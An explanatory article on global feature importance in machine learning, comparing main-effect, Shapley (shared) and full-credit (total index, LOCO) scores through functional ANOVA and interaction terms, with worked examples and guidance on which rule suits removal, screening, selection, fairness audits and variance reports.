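# Crediting feature interactions in global explanations: full credit for every participant, or shares that sum to the total

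## What a global importance score measures, and where interactions enter

A feature importance score measures how much one input of a predictive model, called a feature, matters. In a model that predicts house prices, for example, size and location are features. A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as why the model valued one house at 400,000. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe such an explanation as a vector that holds one signed contribution per feature. A global explanation gives each feature one score for the whole distribution of the data, so it describes how much size or location matters to the model across all houses.

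Global importance scores are hard to define because features often act jointly. A good location may add more to the price of a big house than to the price of a small one. This extra amount belongs to size and location together, but a list with one number per feature has no separate entry for it. If both features receive the full amount, the scores sum to more than the total being explained. If they split it, each score understates how much depends on that feature.

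Averaging local contributions does not produce a usable global score, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose a model outputs a feature that is −1 half the time and 1 the other half. Relative to the average prediction of 0, the feature contributes −1 or 1 to every prediction, but its mean contribution is 0. Some methods therefore average absolute values. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) lists one such score, the mean absolute SHAP value (SHAP is a widely used family of local scores), alongside methods that compare the model's performance before and after controlling for a feature. But when features interact, a feature's own effect and its joint effects can cancel within a local score before the absolute value is taken, as *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) shows. The alternative is to start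 from sets of features and measure what each set achieves over the whole distribution.

### The value function

A value function v assigns each set S of features a number v(S), the amount the features in S achieve together. The empty set has value zero, and the value of the full set is the total.

Computing v(S) requires a version of the model that uses only the features in S. This version, F_S, is the model's prediction averaged over all other features, given the values of those in S. F_S is the overall mean prediction when S is empty and the model itself when S contains every feature.

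One common choice of v is the variance of this restricted prediction, v(S) = Var(F_S(X)). It measures how much of the variation in the model's output the features in S account for, without using the true outcomes. The total is then the full variance of the output. Owen and Prieur (2016) use this form in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*.

The other common choice uses the outcomes and defines v(S) as the prediction error that the features in S remove. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, calculate this as the expected loss of the mean prediction minus the expected loss of F_S. They show that when the loss is squared error and the model predicts the true conditional mean of the outcome Y, this reduction equals the variance of the best prediction of Y from S, so the two forms agree. When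 the model has learned something false, the two forms differ, sometimes by a lot, as a variant of the running example below will show.

The loss can be that of one trained model or that of the best model that could be trained on each set of features. Covert and colleagues use the term universal predictive power for the second case. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) relates the choice to the user's purpose. An engineer wants to understand a specific model, while a geneticist who ranks genes by their influence on a disease wants to understand the data. The definitions below work with either loss.

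### Splitting a function into parts

The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* uses an invented house-price model with two features, size and location. The model predicts 150,000 for a small house in a bad location, 200,000 for a small house in a good location, 250,000 for a big house in a bad location and 400,000 for a big house in a good location. Compared with the small house in a bad location, a good location alone adds 50,000 and a bigger size alone adds 100,000. Adding both to 150,000 gives 300,000, and the remaining 100,000 of the 400,000 prediction is the interaction.

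Functional ANOVA makes the same kind of split but starts from the average house. (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance, a method for experimental tables that goes back to Fisher and Mackenzie in 1923, according to *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022).) Suppose the four kinds of house are equally common, which makes size and location independent. The mean prediction is 250,000. Houses in good locations average 300,000 and houses in bad ones 200,000, so the main effect of location is plus or minus 50,000. Big houses average 325,000 and small ones 175,000, which gives size a main effect of plus or minus 75,000. Whatever remains is the interaction effect. In thousands:

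| House | Prediction | Constant | Location | Size | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, big | 400 | 250 | +50 | +75 | +25 |
| good, small | 200 | 250 | +50 | −75 | −25 |
| bad, big | 250 | 250 | −50 | +75 | −25 |
| bad, small | 150 | 250 | −50 | −75 | +25 |

The interaction looks much smaller than the 100,000 in the textbook's version, though the model is the same. Size adds 50,000 less than its average in a bad location and 50,000 more in a good one, and the ANOVA main effect includes that average. An interaction's magnitude therefore depends on the reference point, which global scores take from the data distribution.

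With d features the split reads

f(x) = constant + main effects + pair effects + … + one effect of all d features,

with one part f_S for every set S of features. To find f_S, take the restricted prediction F_S and subtract the parts of all smaller sets inside S, including the constant. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, give the equivalent closed formula for independent features, which adds and subtracts restricted predictions with alternating signs. The literature also uses the names Hoeffding decomposition and HDMR, and *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) treats all three as one object.

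### Why the variances add up

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of terms. When the features are independent, all those covariances are zero because of how the subtraction works.

The interaction part of two features, f_12 = f − constant − f_1 − f_2, averages to zero over x1 when x2 is held fixed. Averaging turns f into the restricted prediction F_2, which equals the constant plus f_2, and the main effect f_1 averages to zero, so the remaining terms cancel. Similarly, the interaction part of a larger set averages to zero over any one of its features, whatever values the others take.

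The product of the parts for two different sets averages to zero, because at least one feature belongs to only one of the sets. Averaging over that feature first leaves one part unchanged, while the other averages to zero. Independence lets us average over one feature without changing the distribution of the rest. Statisticians call parts whose product averages to zero orthogonal.

The variance of the output is then the sum of the variances of the parts. In the house example, location has variance 2,500, size 5,625 and the interaction 625, all in squared thousands. They sum to 8,750, which is also the variance computed directly from the four predictions. The interaction makes up about 7 per cent of the total.

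### The interaction term m(S)

The ANOVA parts are functions. A global report needs numbers, and one can extract them from any value function by the same subtraction. The interaction term m(S) is the part of v(S) that no smaller group inside S accounts for. For a single feature it is just that feature's value alone. For two features,

m({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}),

and for three,

m({1,2,3}) = v({1,2,3}) − v({1,2}) − v({1,3}) − v({2,3}) + v({1}) + v({2}) + v({3}).

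The single values are added back because subtracting the three pairs removes each single value twice. In general, m(S) is the inclusion-exclusion sum of v(T) over all subsets T of S, with a plus sign when S and T differ by an even number of features and a minus sign when they differ by an odd number. Game theorists call m the Harsanyi dividend, and mathematicians call it the Möbius transform. Adding m(T) over all subsets T of S gives exactly v(S), and m is the only assignment of numbers to sets that does this for every S.

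For the house model and the variance form of v, location alone has value 2,500, size alone 5,625 and both together 8,750. The interaction term is 8,750 − 2,500 − 5,625 = 625, which is the variance of the interaction column in the table. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, prove that m(S) always equals the variance of f_S when the features are independent. They also show that if v(S) is instead the restricted prediction for one particular input, m(S) is the value of f_S at that input, so the local term is a signed amount while the global one is a variance.

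When features depend on each other, m(S) can be negative, unlike a variance, because it then includes covariances between the parts. If x1 and x2 are exact copies with variance 1 and the model outputs x1, each feature alone has value 1, both together also have value 1, and m({1,2}) = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Such a negative term indicates redundancy, meaning that the features carry overlapping information. Fumagalli and colleagues found one between latitude and longitude in a model of California house prices.

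### A running example

The lecture slides Interpretable Machine Learning's *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)* contain an example small enough to work out by hand. Four features x1 to x4 are independent, and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome is

y = x1·x2 + x3 + noise,

where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. Assume a model that has learned the pattern exactly, f(x) = x1·x2 + x3.

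Knowing x1 alone does not help predict the product x1·x2. If x1 is 1, the product is still −1 or 1 with equal probability, so the best prediction remains 0. The same is true of x2, but the two together determine the product. The only nonzero ANOVA parts are therefore f_3 = x3 and f_12 = x1·x2.

| Set S | v(S) | m(S) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 1 | 1 |
| x4 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 |
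| x1, x3 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, x3 | 1 | 0 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 2 | 0 |

Adding x4 to any set changes nothing. The total is 2, of which 1 comes from x3 and 1 from the pair of x1 and x2. The loss form gives the same numbers. Always predicting the mean gives an expected squared error of 3, the full variance of y. The model reduces this error by 2, to 1, which is the noise that no feature can explain.

The two forms can give different values when the model is flawed. Suppose training went wrong and produced the model x1·x2 + x3 + x4. Its output variance is 3, and the variance form gives x4 a value of 1 because the output varies with x4. But the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2, so the loss form gives x4 a value of −1. In general, for squared error and independent features, m(S) equals twice the covariance of y with f_S, minus the variance of f_S. This reduces to the variance of f_S when the model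 is correct and becomes negative when f_S is mostly error. A negative term in a loss-based report can therefore come from a bad model as well as from redundant features.

### Two words with several meanings

Additivity here means that the scores of the individual features sum exactly to the total. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and neural network researchers call it completeness. Shapley's additivity axiom, which Owen and Prieur list separately from efficiency, is a different property. It requires each feature's score for the sum of two value functions to equal the sum of its scores for the two functions. A method can satisfy this axiom even if its scores sum to more than the total.

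An additive model, by contrast, is a function with main effects and no interactions. Ferrere and colleagues, for example, describe generalized additive models as keeping only the first-order parts. Covert and colleagues use "additive importance measures" to mean methods whose scores, summed over a set of features, approximate the value of that set up to a constant. Their class includes methods that approximate v only when at most one feature is missing, and the scores of those methods need not sum to the total.

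Sensitivity here means that a score gives a feature full credit for every way it matters, including all its joint effects. The field called sensitivity analysis studies how the variance of a model's output depends on its inputs, and its indices need not have this property. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), use the word for an axiom about local scores. Their Sensitivity(a) applies when an input differs from a reference input in exactly one feature and the two predictions differ, and it requires only that this feature receive a nonzero score. The axiom follows from completeness, because a feature that alone changes must receive the whole difference in the prediction. Integrated Gradients, the method in that paper, satisfies both axioms. Full credit is a much stronger requirement, because it also covers cases in which several features change at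 once.

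## Why full credit and an exact sum cannot both hold

The interaction terms m(S) break the total into pieces, one for each set of features. A score for feature i draws on the pieces whose sets contain i, and the common scoring rules differ in how much of each piece they count. If that fraction depends only on the number of features in the set, the rule has the form

score of i = sum of w(|S|) · m(S) over all sets S that contain i,

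where |S| is the number of features in S and w(s) is the weight on sets of s features. Choosing a rule then means choosing the numbers w(1), w(2), …, w(d).

### Three choices of weight

A main-effect score sets w(1) = 1 and all other weights to 0, so it equals v({i}), the amount the feature achieves alone. Full credit sets every weight to 1. Equal sharing sets w(s) = 1/s, so each feature in a pair receives half of the pair's term and each feature in a group of three receives a third. Equal sharing gives the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley derived in 1953 from axioms about dividing the proceeds of cooperation.

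This classification comes from Fumagalli and colleagues, who call the three scores the pure, partial and full effect. They define the full effect of feature i as the total minus the value of all features except i. The total is the sum of all interaction terms, and the value without i is the sum of the terms whose sets do not contain i. Subtracting therefore leaves every term that involves i, each with a weight of 1.

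The running example has two nonzero terms, m({x3}) = 1 and m({x1, x2}) = 1, which gives these scores:

| Feature | Main-effect score | Shared credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The total is 2, and only the shared scores sum to it. The main-effect scores leave out the product x1·x2, so x1 looks as useless as x4. The full-credit scores correctly show that removing any one of x1, x2 and x3 causes a loss of 1. But for x1 and x2 this is the same loss, that of the product, which disappears when either is removed.

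### The weight as a probability

Game theorists usually build such scores by averaging gains. The gain from adding feature i to a set S of other features is v(S with i) − v(S), and the average is taken over all S, with weights that depend only on the size of S. These scores are called semivalues. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, proves that every semivalue belongs to the family above and gives the formula for w.

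The gain from adding i to S includes the term m(T), for a group T containing i, exactly when S already contains the rest of T. So w(s) is the probability that a feature's s − 1 partners are already present when it is added. For s > 1, this probability is 0 in a main-effect score, which adds the feature to the empty set, and 1 under full credit, which adds it last. If the features are added in random order, a given member of a group of s is the last of that group to be added with probability 1/s, and w(s) = 1/s gives the Shapley value.

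Another well-known semivalue, the Banzhaf value, comes from the study of voting. It gives every set S the same weight, which amounts to including each other feature with probability one half. In an interaction among s features, a feature's s − 1 partners are all present with probability 1/2^(s−1), so each feature receives half of a pair's term and a quarter of a three-way term. On the running example, the Banzhaf scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which sum to 2 and match equal sharing. The two agree only because the example has no interaction larger than a pair. For a three-way interaction worth 1, the three Banzhaf scores sum to 0.75.

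### Only equal shares always add up

Take any weights w and add the scores of all features. A term m(S) appears once for each feature in S, each time with weight w(|S|), so

sum of scores = sum of |S| · w(|S|) · m(S) over all sets S.

The total is the unweighted sum of m(S). If w(s) = 1/s, every factor |S| · w(|S|) equals 1, so the two sums agree for every value function.

Only the weights w(s) = 1/s make the scores sum to the total for every model. Take a model that outputs the product of s independent features, each −1 or 1 with equal probability. As with x1·x2 in the running example, every smaller set has value 0, so the only nonzero interaction term is the full group's, which is worth 1. Each of the s features scores w(s), so the scores sum to s · w(s). This sum must equal the total, 1, so w(s) = 1/s. The same argument holds for every s from 1 to d, so it fixes all the weights.

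The value functions in this argument come from actual models, so the argument still applies when restricted to variances of model outputs. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) and *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) both state the corresponding result in game theory, that the Shapley value is the only semivalue whose scores always sum to the total.

Other weights can give the right sum for a particular model, as the Banzhaf value did above, but not for every model. A user who does not know in advance how large the interactions are cannot count on the sum being right.

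### Unequal shares do not help

Letting the weight depend on which features are in the set, as well as on how many, allows many other exact sums but still doesn't give every participant full credit. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes a large class of rules that divide each interaction term among its members in non-negative fractions that sum to 1. All of these rules reproduce the total, and the Shapley value is the one with equal fractions.

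Mazo (2024), in *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis*, works out which weights on the gains give an exact sum and uses a three-feature example to show that the Shapley weights are not the only ones. The weights in his example are equivalent to adding the features in the fixed order 3, 2, 1 and giving each feature the gain from adding it. In the running example, x3 would receive 1. x2 would receive 0 because it interacts only with x1, which has not yet been added, and x1 would then receive the whole interaction, 1. The scores sum to 2, but x2 has the same score as the irrelevant x4.

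No such division can give every participant full credit. If the fractions for a pair sum to 1, one partner can receive the whole term only if the other receives nothing. The conflict does not depend on the form of the rule. For a model that outputs x1·x2, full credit requires x1 and x2 to score 1 each, while an exact sum requires their scores to add up to 1.

Rescaling does not help either. Dividing full-credit scores by a suitable constant makes them sum to the total. In the running example the constant is 1.5, and x1, x2 and x3 each score 0.67 after rescaling. But x3 interacts with nothing and scored exactly 1 under every rule in the table. Its rescaled score is lower because of an interaction between two other features, and would return to 1 if the model had no x1·x2 term. Rescaling preserves the ranking of the full-credit scores, but an individual score no longer measures either the loss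 from removing the feature or its share of the total.

### How far each sum misses

The sum formula also gives the size of the error. Under full credit, each term appears |S| times where the total includes it once, so

full-credit sum − total = sum of (|S| − 1) · m(S) over all sets S.

Single features drop out because |S| − 1 is zero for them. A pair's term is counted once too often and a ten-way term nine times too often. With independent features and the variance form of v, no term is negative, so the full-credit scores exceed the total whenever the model has any interaction at all. (Correlated features can produce negative terms, and these can offset the excess.)

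Main-effect scores miss in the other direction. They omit every term with two or more features and count the rest correctly, so

total − main-effect sum = sum of m(S) over all sets S with at least two features.

In the running example both errors equal 1, the value of the pair. The errors always match when no interaction involves more than two features, because the main-effect sum leaves out each pair's term once and the full-credit sum counts it one extra time. Each feature's shared score is then also the midpoint between its main-effect and full-credit scores. Larger interactions break both patterns. For a three-way interaction worth 1, the main-effect sum is 1 too low and the full-credit sum is 2 too high, while each feature's shared score is 0.33, below the midpoint of 0.5.

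The conflict can matter little in practice, as in the house-price model from the textbook chapter. The main-effect scores are 2,500 for location and 5,625 for size, which sum to 8,125 against a total of 8,750. Full credit adds the interaction term of 625 to each score, giving 3,125 and 6,250, which sum to 9,375. Both sums are off by about 7 per cent, and size scores about twice as high as location under every rule.

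*A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (Goda, 2020) describes these mismatches as a practical weakness of both kinds of score, because they can make it harder to judge whether one input matters more than another. It is less clear whether an exact sum solves this problem, because shared scores can rank features differently from full-credit scores.

### Mean dimension

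The excess under full credit is also useful as a measurement. Suppose the features are independent, v is the variance form and each full-credit score is divided by the total variance. The sum of the results is

sum of |S| · m(S) / total over all sets S.

This is the average of the set sizes |S|, weighted by each set's share of the variance, and is called the mean dimension of the model. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) credits Liu and Owen (2006) with the link between this average and the sum of full-credit scores. The link saves a lot of computation because the average runs over 2^d − 1 sets, while the sum needs only d scores.

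The mean dimension ranges from 1 for a model without interactions to d for a model that consists of a single interaction of all d features. It is 3/2 = 1.5 for the running example and 1.07 for the house-price model.

A formula with many products does not necessarily have a high mean dimension. Hoyt and Owen's expression for products of independent factors gives a mean dimension of 10 for ten factors that each have mean 0, but about 5 for ten factors that each have mean 1 and variance 1. The second value is lower because a factor that varies around a nonzero average also has effects that do not depend on the other factors.

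Hoyt and Owen also measured a neural network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels. For the ten values the network computes just before its final step, the mean dimensions ranged from 1.35 to 2.0, so full-credit scores for the pixels would sum to between 1.35 and 2 times the variance. They conclude that the network uses pixels mostly one, two or three at a time and that interactions of 100 or more pixels cannot matter much. The second claim follows from the measured maximum of 2. If a fraction p of the variance came from sets of at least 100 pixels, the mean dimension would be at least (1 − p) + 100p, so p can be at most 1/99, or about 1 per cent. However, the definition of mean dimension assumes independent inputs, and neighbouring pixels in real images are correlated. These figures are therefore a better description of the function the network computes than of its behaviour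 on real digits.

### When the rules disagree about the ranking

A model has four independent features, z1 to z4, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and outputs 0.71·z1 + z2·z3·z4. The first term depends only on z1 and has a variance of about 0.5 (0.71 squared). The second term is a three-way interaction with variance 1, and none of its three features has a main effect.

| Feature | Main-effect score | Shared credit | Full credit |
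|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z2, z3, z4 (each) | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Equal sharing ranks z1 first, while full credit ranks it last. The scores of z1 are the same in every column, so the reversal comes entirely from how the rules treat the three-way interaction.

Suppose one feature has only a main effect M, and another has no effect except through an s-way interaction worth I. Full credit ranks the first feature higher when M is greater than I, and equal sharing does when M is greater than I/s, so the two rules disagree when M is between I/s and I. This range widens as s grows. With ten participants and an interaction worth 1, a main effect of 0.11 puts the first feature ahead under equal sharing, although removing any one of the ten participants reduces the model's output by about nine times as much as removing the first feature.

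### What sharing loses

Suppose that no interaction term is negative. Then every feature that takes part in a positive term gets a positive shared score, whereas the main-effect score gives x1 and x2 zero. Sharing divides each term by at most d, so the full-credit score is between one and d times the shared score.

For independent inputs, the shared score is also never below the main-effect score. Iooss and Prieur (2017) note in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* that the other two scores therefore give computable lower and upper bounds on the shared score. They also show that these bounds can fail when the inputs depend on each other.

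A shared score doesn't show how much of the effect depends on a feature, because it also reflects the feature's number of partners. For example, a model that outputs x1·x2 and one that outputs x1·x2·x5, where x5 is another independent feature that is −1 or 1, both have an output variance of 1 and lose all of it without x1. Yet the shared score of x1 is 0.5 in the first model and 0.33 in the second. In a product of ten such features, it would be 0.1.

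A shared score of 0.1 can therefore belong to a feature whose removal lowers the total by 0.1 or to one whose removal lowers it by 1, and the shared scores alone don't distinguish the two. Full credit does, but it would give each of the ten features in the ten-way product a score of 1, the same scores they would get if each contributed 1 on its own.

Reporting several rules side by side resolves this ambiguity but leaves another. Suppose one model outputs x1·x2 + x3·x4 and another outputs x1·x3 + x2·x4. In both models, every feature belongs to exactly one pair worth 1, so every feature scores w(2) whatever the weights are. The main-effect, shared and full-credit scores are therefore the same for both models, although x1 interacts with x2 in one and with x3 in the other. Fried proves the general result that all semivalues together determine only the sum of a feature's interaction terms at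 each set size. With three features or fewer, these sums are enough to recover the whole value function. With ten features, they supply 91 independent numbers, while the value function has 1,023.

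## Choosing a rule by the question the scores must answer

The three rules score x1 at 0, 0.5 and 1 for its part in the product x1·x2, and each score is the right answer to some question. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) complain that Shapley values now have so many versions that analysts lack a systematic way to draw conclusions from them, and they ask what insight the analyst is looking for. An analyst can choose between full and shared credit by answering the same question. We assume throughout that the features are independent.

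### Removing one feature

A hospital may want to know how much worse its risk model would predict if it stopped running one expensive blood test. Full credit gives this number directly. The full-credit score of feature i is the total minus the value of all the other features. In the loss form, both values are error reductions from the same starting point, the mean prediction, so the starting point cancels:

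full credit of i = expected loss without i − expected loss with all features.

This holds for any loss function. For squared error and a correct model f, the score is also a variance, as Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, show for a method called LOCO (leave out covariates). Without feature i, the best prediction is f averaged over x_i. The error of that prediction is the original noise plus the gap between f and its average. The noise has mean zero whatever the features are, so the two parts don't interfere, and the expected squared error rises by the mean square of the gap. That is the variance x_i causes in the output while the other features stay fixed, averaged over their values. Sensitivity analysts divide it by the total variance and call the result the total Sobol' index. (The first-order Sobol' index is the main-effect score divided by the same total.)

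In the running example, removing x1 raises the squared error by 1, from 1 to 2. This increase equals x1's full-credit score and is twice its shared score of 0.5.

Freezing a feature in an existing model changes the output more than averaging over it does. If an analyst draws the frozen value at random from the feature's distribution, the mean squared change in the output is twice the full-credit score, because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice their variance. For instance, setting x1 to 1 turns the model into x2 + x3, which is off by 2 half the time, so the mean squared change is 2.

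### Removing several features at once

The loss from removing a group G is the sum of all interaction terms m(S) whose sets S contain at least one member of G. Each term counts once, even if S contains several members of G, because an interaction disappears as soon as one participant is missing. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (Ruess, 2024) gives the variance form of this formula.

Adding up the full-credit scores of the group counts the same terms, but more often. If k members of S belong to G, the sum includes m(S) k times. Therefore

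sum of full-credit scores over G − loss from removing G = sum of (k − 1) · m(S) over all sets S that overlap G.

With independent features and the variance form, no m(S) is negative, so the right-hand side cannot be negative. The sum of the full-credit scores is therefore an upper bound on the loss from removing the group, which makes the scores safe for planning removals. They don't work as percentages, because they count interactions more than once.

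Shared scores err on the other side. Their sum over G includes the fraction k/|S| of each term, which is at most 1, so it is a lower bound on the loss. For the running example:

| Group removed | Sum of shared scores | Actual loss | Sum of full-credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x1, x3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The upper bound is exact when the group's members don't interact with each other, as with x1 and x3. At worst, it is too high by a factor equal to the group's size. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) notes that the total index is defined for any subset of features, so an analyst who needs a more precise figure can compute the group's loss directly. The bound can fail for loss-based scores of a flawed model, whose interaction terms may be negative.

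### Finding features to fix or drop

Sensitivity analysts distinguish two easily confused tasks, factor prioritisation and factor fixing. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) defines factor prioritisation as the search for the input that would reduce the output variance most if its true value were known. That input is the one most worth measuring more accurately. Factor fixing is the search for inputs that can be set to any value in their range without changing the outcome much, so that fixing them simplifies the model.

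*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) assigns main-effect scores to prioritisation and full-credit scores to fixing. The input x1 illustrates why. Learning x1 alone does not reduce the uncertainty about the output, so it is a poor first choice for an expensive measurement, but a model that ignores x1 loses half of what it explains. Screening still relies on total indices. For example, *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (2026) tests how well different sets of model runs identify negligible inputs by comparing normalised total indices with a threshold of 0.001, on a function where 12 of the 20 inputs are weak.

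Screening with shared scores can discard features that matter jointly. Suppose six features take part in one six-way interaction worth 5 per cent of the variance and have no other effect, and the analyst drops every feature that scores below 1 per cent. Equal sharing gives each feature about 0.83 per cent, so the analyst drops all six and the model loses the whole 5 per cent. Under full credit, each feature scores 5 per cent and is kept.

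A cut-off on the sum of the dropped scores does not fix this. If the analyst allows dropped features to add up to 1 per cent of shared credit, one of the six fits within the limit at 0.83 per cent, and removing it destroys the interaction. With full-credit scores, the analyst can safely drop features from the lowest score upwards, stopping before the running sum exceeds the acceptable loss, because the removal bound guarantees that the actual loss is no greater than that sum. A cut-off per feature gives a weaker guarantee, because the possible loss depends on how many features fall below it. For example, removing twelve features with full-credit scores under 0.1 per cent each can cause a total loss of up to 1.2 per cent.

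Full credit is safe in this way, but it keeps too many features. If the analyst in the example could accept a loss of 6 per cent, they would remove only one of the six features, because each has a score of 5 and two scores add up to 10. Removing all six would lose only 5 per cent. Recomputing the scores after each removal solves the problem here, because the other five scores drop to zero once the first feature is removed.

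Shared scores can also be used for screening. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) points out that an input with a Shapley effect of exactly zero has no influence and can be fixed. Estimates are rarely exactly zero, though, so screening needs a cut-off for small scores. The previous section showed that, with d independent features, full credit is at most d times the shared score. A cut-off of 1/d per cent on the shared score therefore ensures that dropping any one feature below the cut-off would lose no more than 1 per cent of the output variance. With 20 features the cut-off is 0.05 per cent, which will keep many features that have no interactions and could safely be dropped.

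Shared scores are safe for screening in models without interactions. Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti (2024) state that an analyst can safely drop a variable of negligible Shapley importance from a generalised additive model, which contains only main effects. With independent features, all the rules give the same scores for such a model.

Another option is to replace the average. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) argue that averaging a feature's gains over all sets suits attribution but not selection. They take the smallest gain instead, to discard features that duplicate others. Their method requires that a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. The running example violates this condition because x1 adds 0 to the empty set and 1 to a set that contains x2. When features are independent, a feature's gain never shrinks as others are added to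 the set, so the smallest gain is the main-effect score, and the method would discard both x1 and x2.

### Selecting the best few features

In *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) use toy games to argue that Shapley's axioms can work against the goals of feature selection. Suppose, for example, that three passengers would pay 3, 7 and 10 for separate taxis, but if they share one they pay only for the longest trip. Their Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. The third passenger alone accounts for the full 10, so a selection procedure needs only that passenger, but the other two are still credited with 4 between them. The example depends on overlap between the players, which would correspond to redundant features, and it cannot occur with independent ones.

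Interactions can mislead a selection procedure even when the features are independent. Take three such features with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the output be

2·x2 + 2·x3 + 2.2·x1·x2 + 2.2·x1·x3.

The two main effects have variance 4 each, and the two interactions have variance 4.84 each.

| Feature | Main-effect score | Shared credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 4.84 | 9.68 |
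| x2, x3 (each) | 4 | 6.42 | 8.84 |

Someone who selects two features by their shared scores keeps x2 and x3, which together explain 8. But x1 with either x2 or x3 explains 4 + 4.84 = 8.84. Full credit ranks x1 first, so it leads to a better pair.

However, full credit does not solve the selection problem in general, because it measures the effect of removing one feature from the complete set, not of keeping only a few. In a model that outputs x1·x2 + x3·x4, all four features score 1, but keeping x1 and x2 preserves half the variance, while keeping x1 and x3 preserves none. No rule that gives each feature a single number can show this, so a user who wants the best small set has to evaluate sets. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), also by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, notes that methods that select a set of features do not seem to satisfy any counterpart of the efficiency axiom, because they output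 a set and have nothing to divide.

### Checking for a protected or leaked attribute

An auditor who checks a lending model for reliance on gender wants to know whether the output depends on gender at all, including jointly with other inputs. Full credit in its variance form suits this purpose because, with independent features, the score is zero only if the output does not vary with gender for any combination of the other inputs. A main-effect score can be zero even when gender affects the output through interactions. Sharing can reduce the score for a real dependence to below the auditor's limit. For example, if gender takes part in a ten-way interaction that accounts for 5 per cent of the variance, its share is 0.5 per cent.

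Ruess gives a legal example from the work of Kimberlé Crenshaw. A court dismissed a discrimination suit by Black women because the employer had hired women, although all the women hired in that period were white. If a model scores Black women 0 and every other applicant 1, and gender and ethnicity each have two equally common values, the output variance is 0.1875. Gender alone explains a third of it, ethnicity alone another third, and the interaction the rest. Each attribute's full-credit score is two thirds, and removing both attributes removes all the variance. In a more extreme model that favours white women and Black men equally over everyone else, both main-effect scores would be zero.

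Ruess nonetheless favors shared credit in fairness analysis, arguing that only it meets a short list of requirements, including that the scores sum to the total variance. He rejects Sobol' indices mainly because they are hard to interpret when inputs depend on each other. That objection does not apply to independent inputs, and an auditor who limits how much a model may rely on an attribute does not need scores that sum to a total. For a set of protected attributes, the relevant figure is the loss from removing the whole set, which also includes interactions between protected and ordinary attributes.

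The value function matters as much as the rule here. In the flawed model x1·x2 + x3 + x4, the irrelevant x4 scores 1 in the variance form and −1 in the loss form. If x4 is a protected attribute, a ranking by the loss form would put it last, although the model's output depends on it.

For a leaked attribute the loss form is the right one. A leaked column carries information about the outcome that will not exist when the model is in use, such as a record of a treatment that doctors only give after the diagnosis. Its full-credit score is the part of the measured accuracy that will vanish in practice if the model averages over the missing column. (A low score clears an attribute only if no other feature can stand in for it, which independence guarantees and real data often do not.)

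### Dividing explained variance for a report

Some users need to divide a total among features. They may report, for example, that a model explains 80 per cent of the variation in crop yields and then show how much of this comes from rainfall, soil and fertiliser. Readers will add these figures up, even if they aren't asked to, and only shared credit ensures that the figures sum to 80 per cent.

In the house-price model, equal shares attribute 2,812.5 of the variance to location and 5,937.5 to size, or 32 and 68 per cent. Full credit gives 36 and 71 per cent, which is only slightly different. The difference is larger in the running example, where full credit gives three features 50 per cent each and equal shares give them 25, 25 and 50 per cent.

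The shares of several variables can also be added to give the share of the group. A report can therefore merge the rows for all weather variables without recalculating anything. The merged figure is still a share of the credit, so it understates the loss from removing the weather variables whenever they interact with other variables.

### Should importance be additive?

Researchers disagree about whether importance scores should sum exactly to the total. In 2014 the statistician Art Owen proposed treating the variance explained as the output of a team of variables and dividing it among them using the Shapley value, the only method that meets criteria he considers intuitively necessary. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016) developed the proposal in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* and gave the scores their usual name, Shapley effects. They object that the older measures, main-effect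 and full-credit scores, need not sum to the variance, and that analysts report both because neither handles interactions adequately. With shares, every score is a percentage of the variance and no part of the variance is counted twice.

Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason to expect importance to be additive, and write that one might expect the opposite when features interact. They ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature with ten times the score of another is ten times as important. In their view, LOCO has a plain meaning because it is the increase in prediction error when the feature is removed. They also object that a Shapley value averages over all subsets of the features, most of which would make poor models that nobody intends to use.

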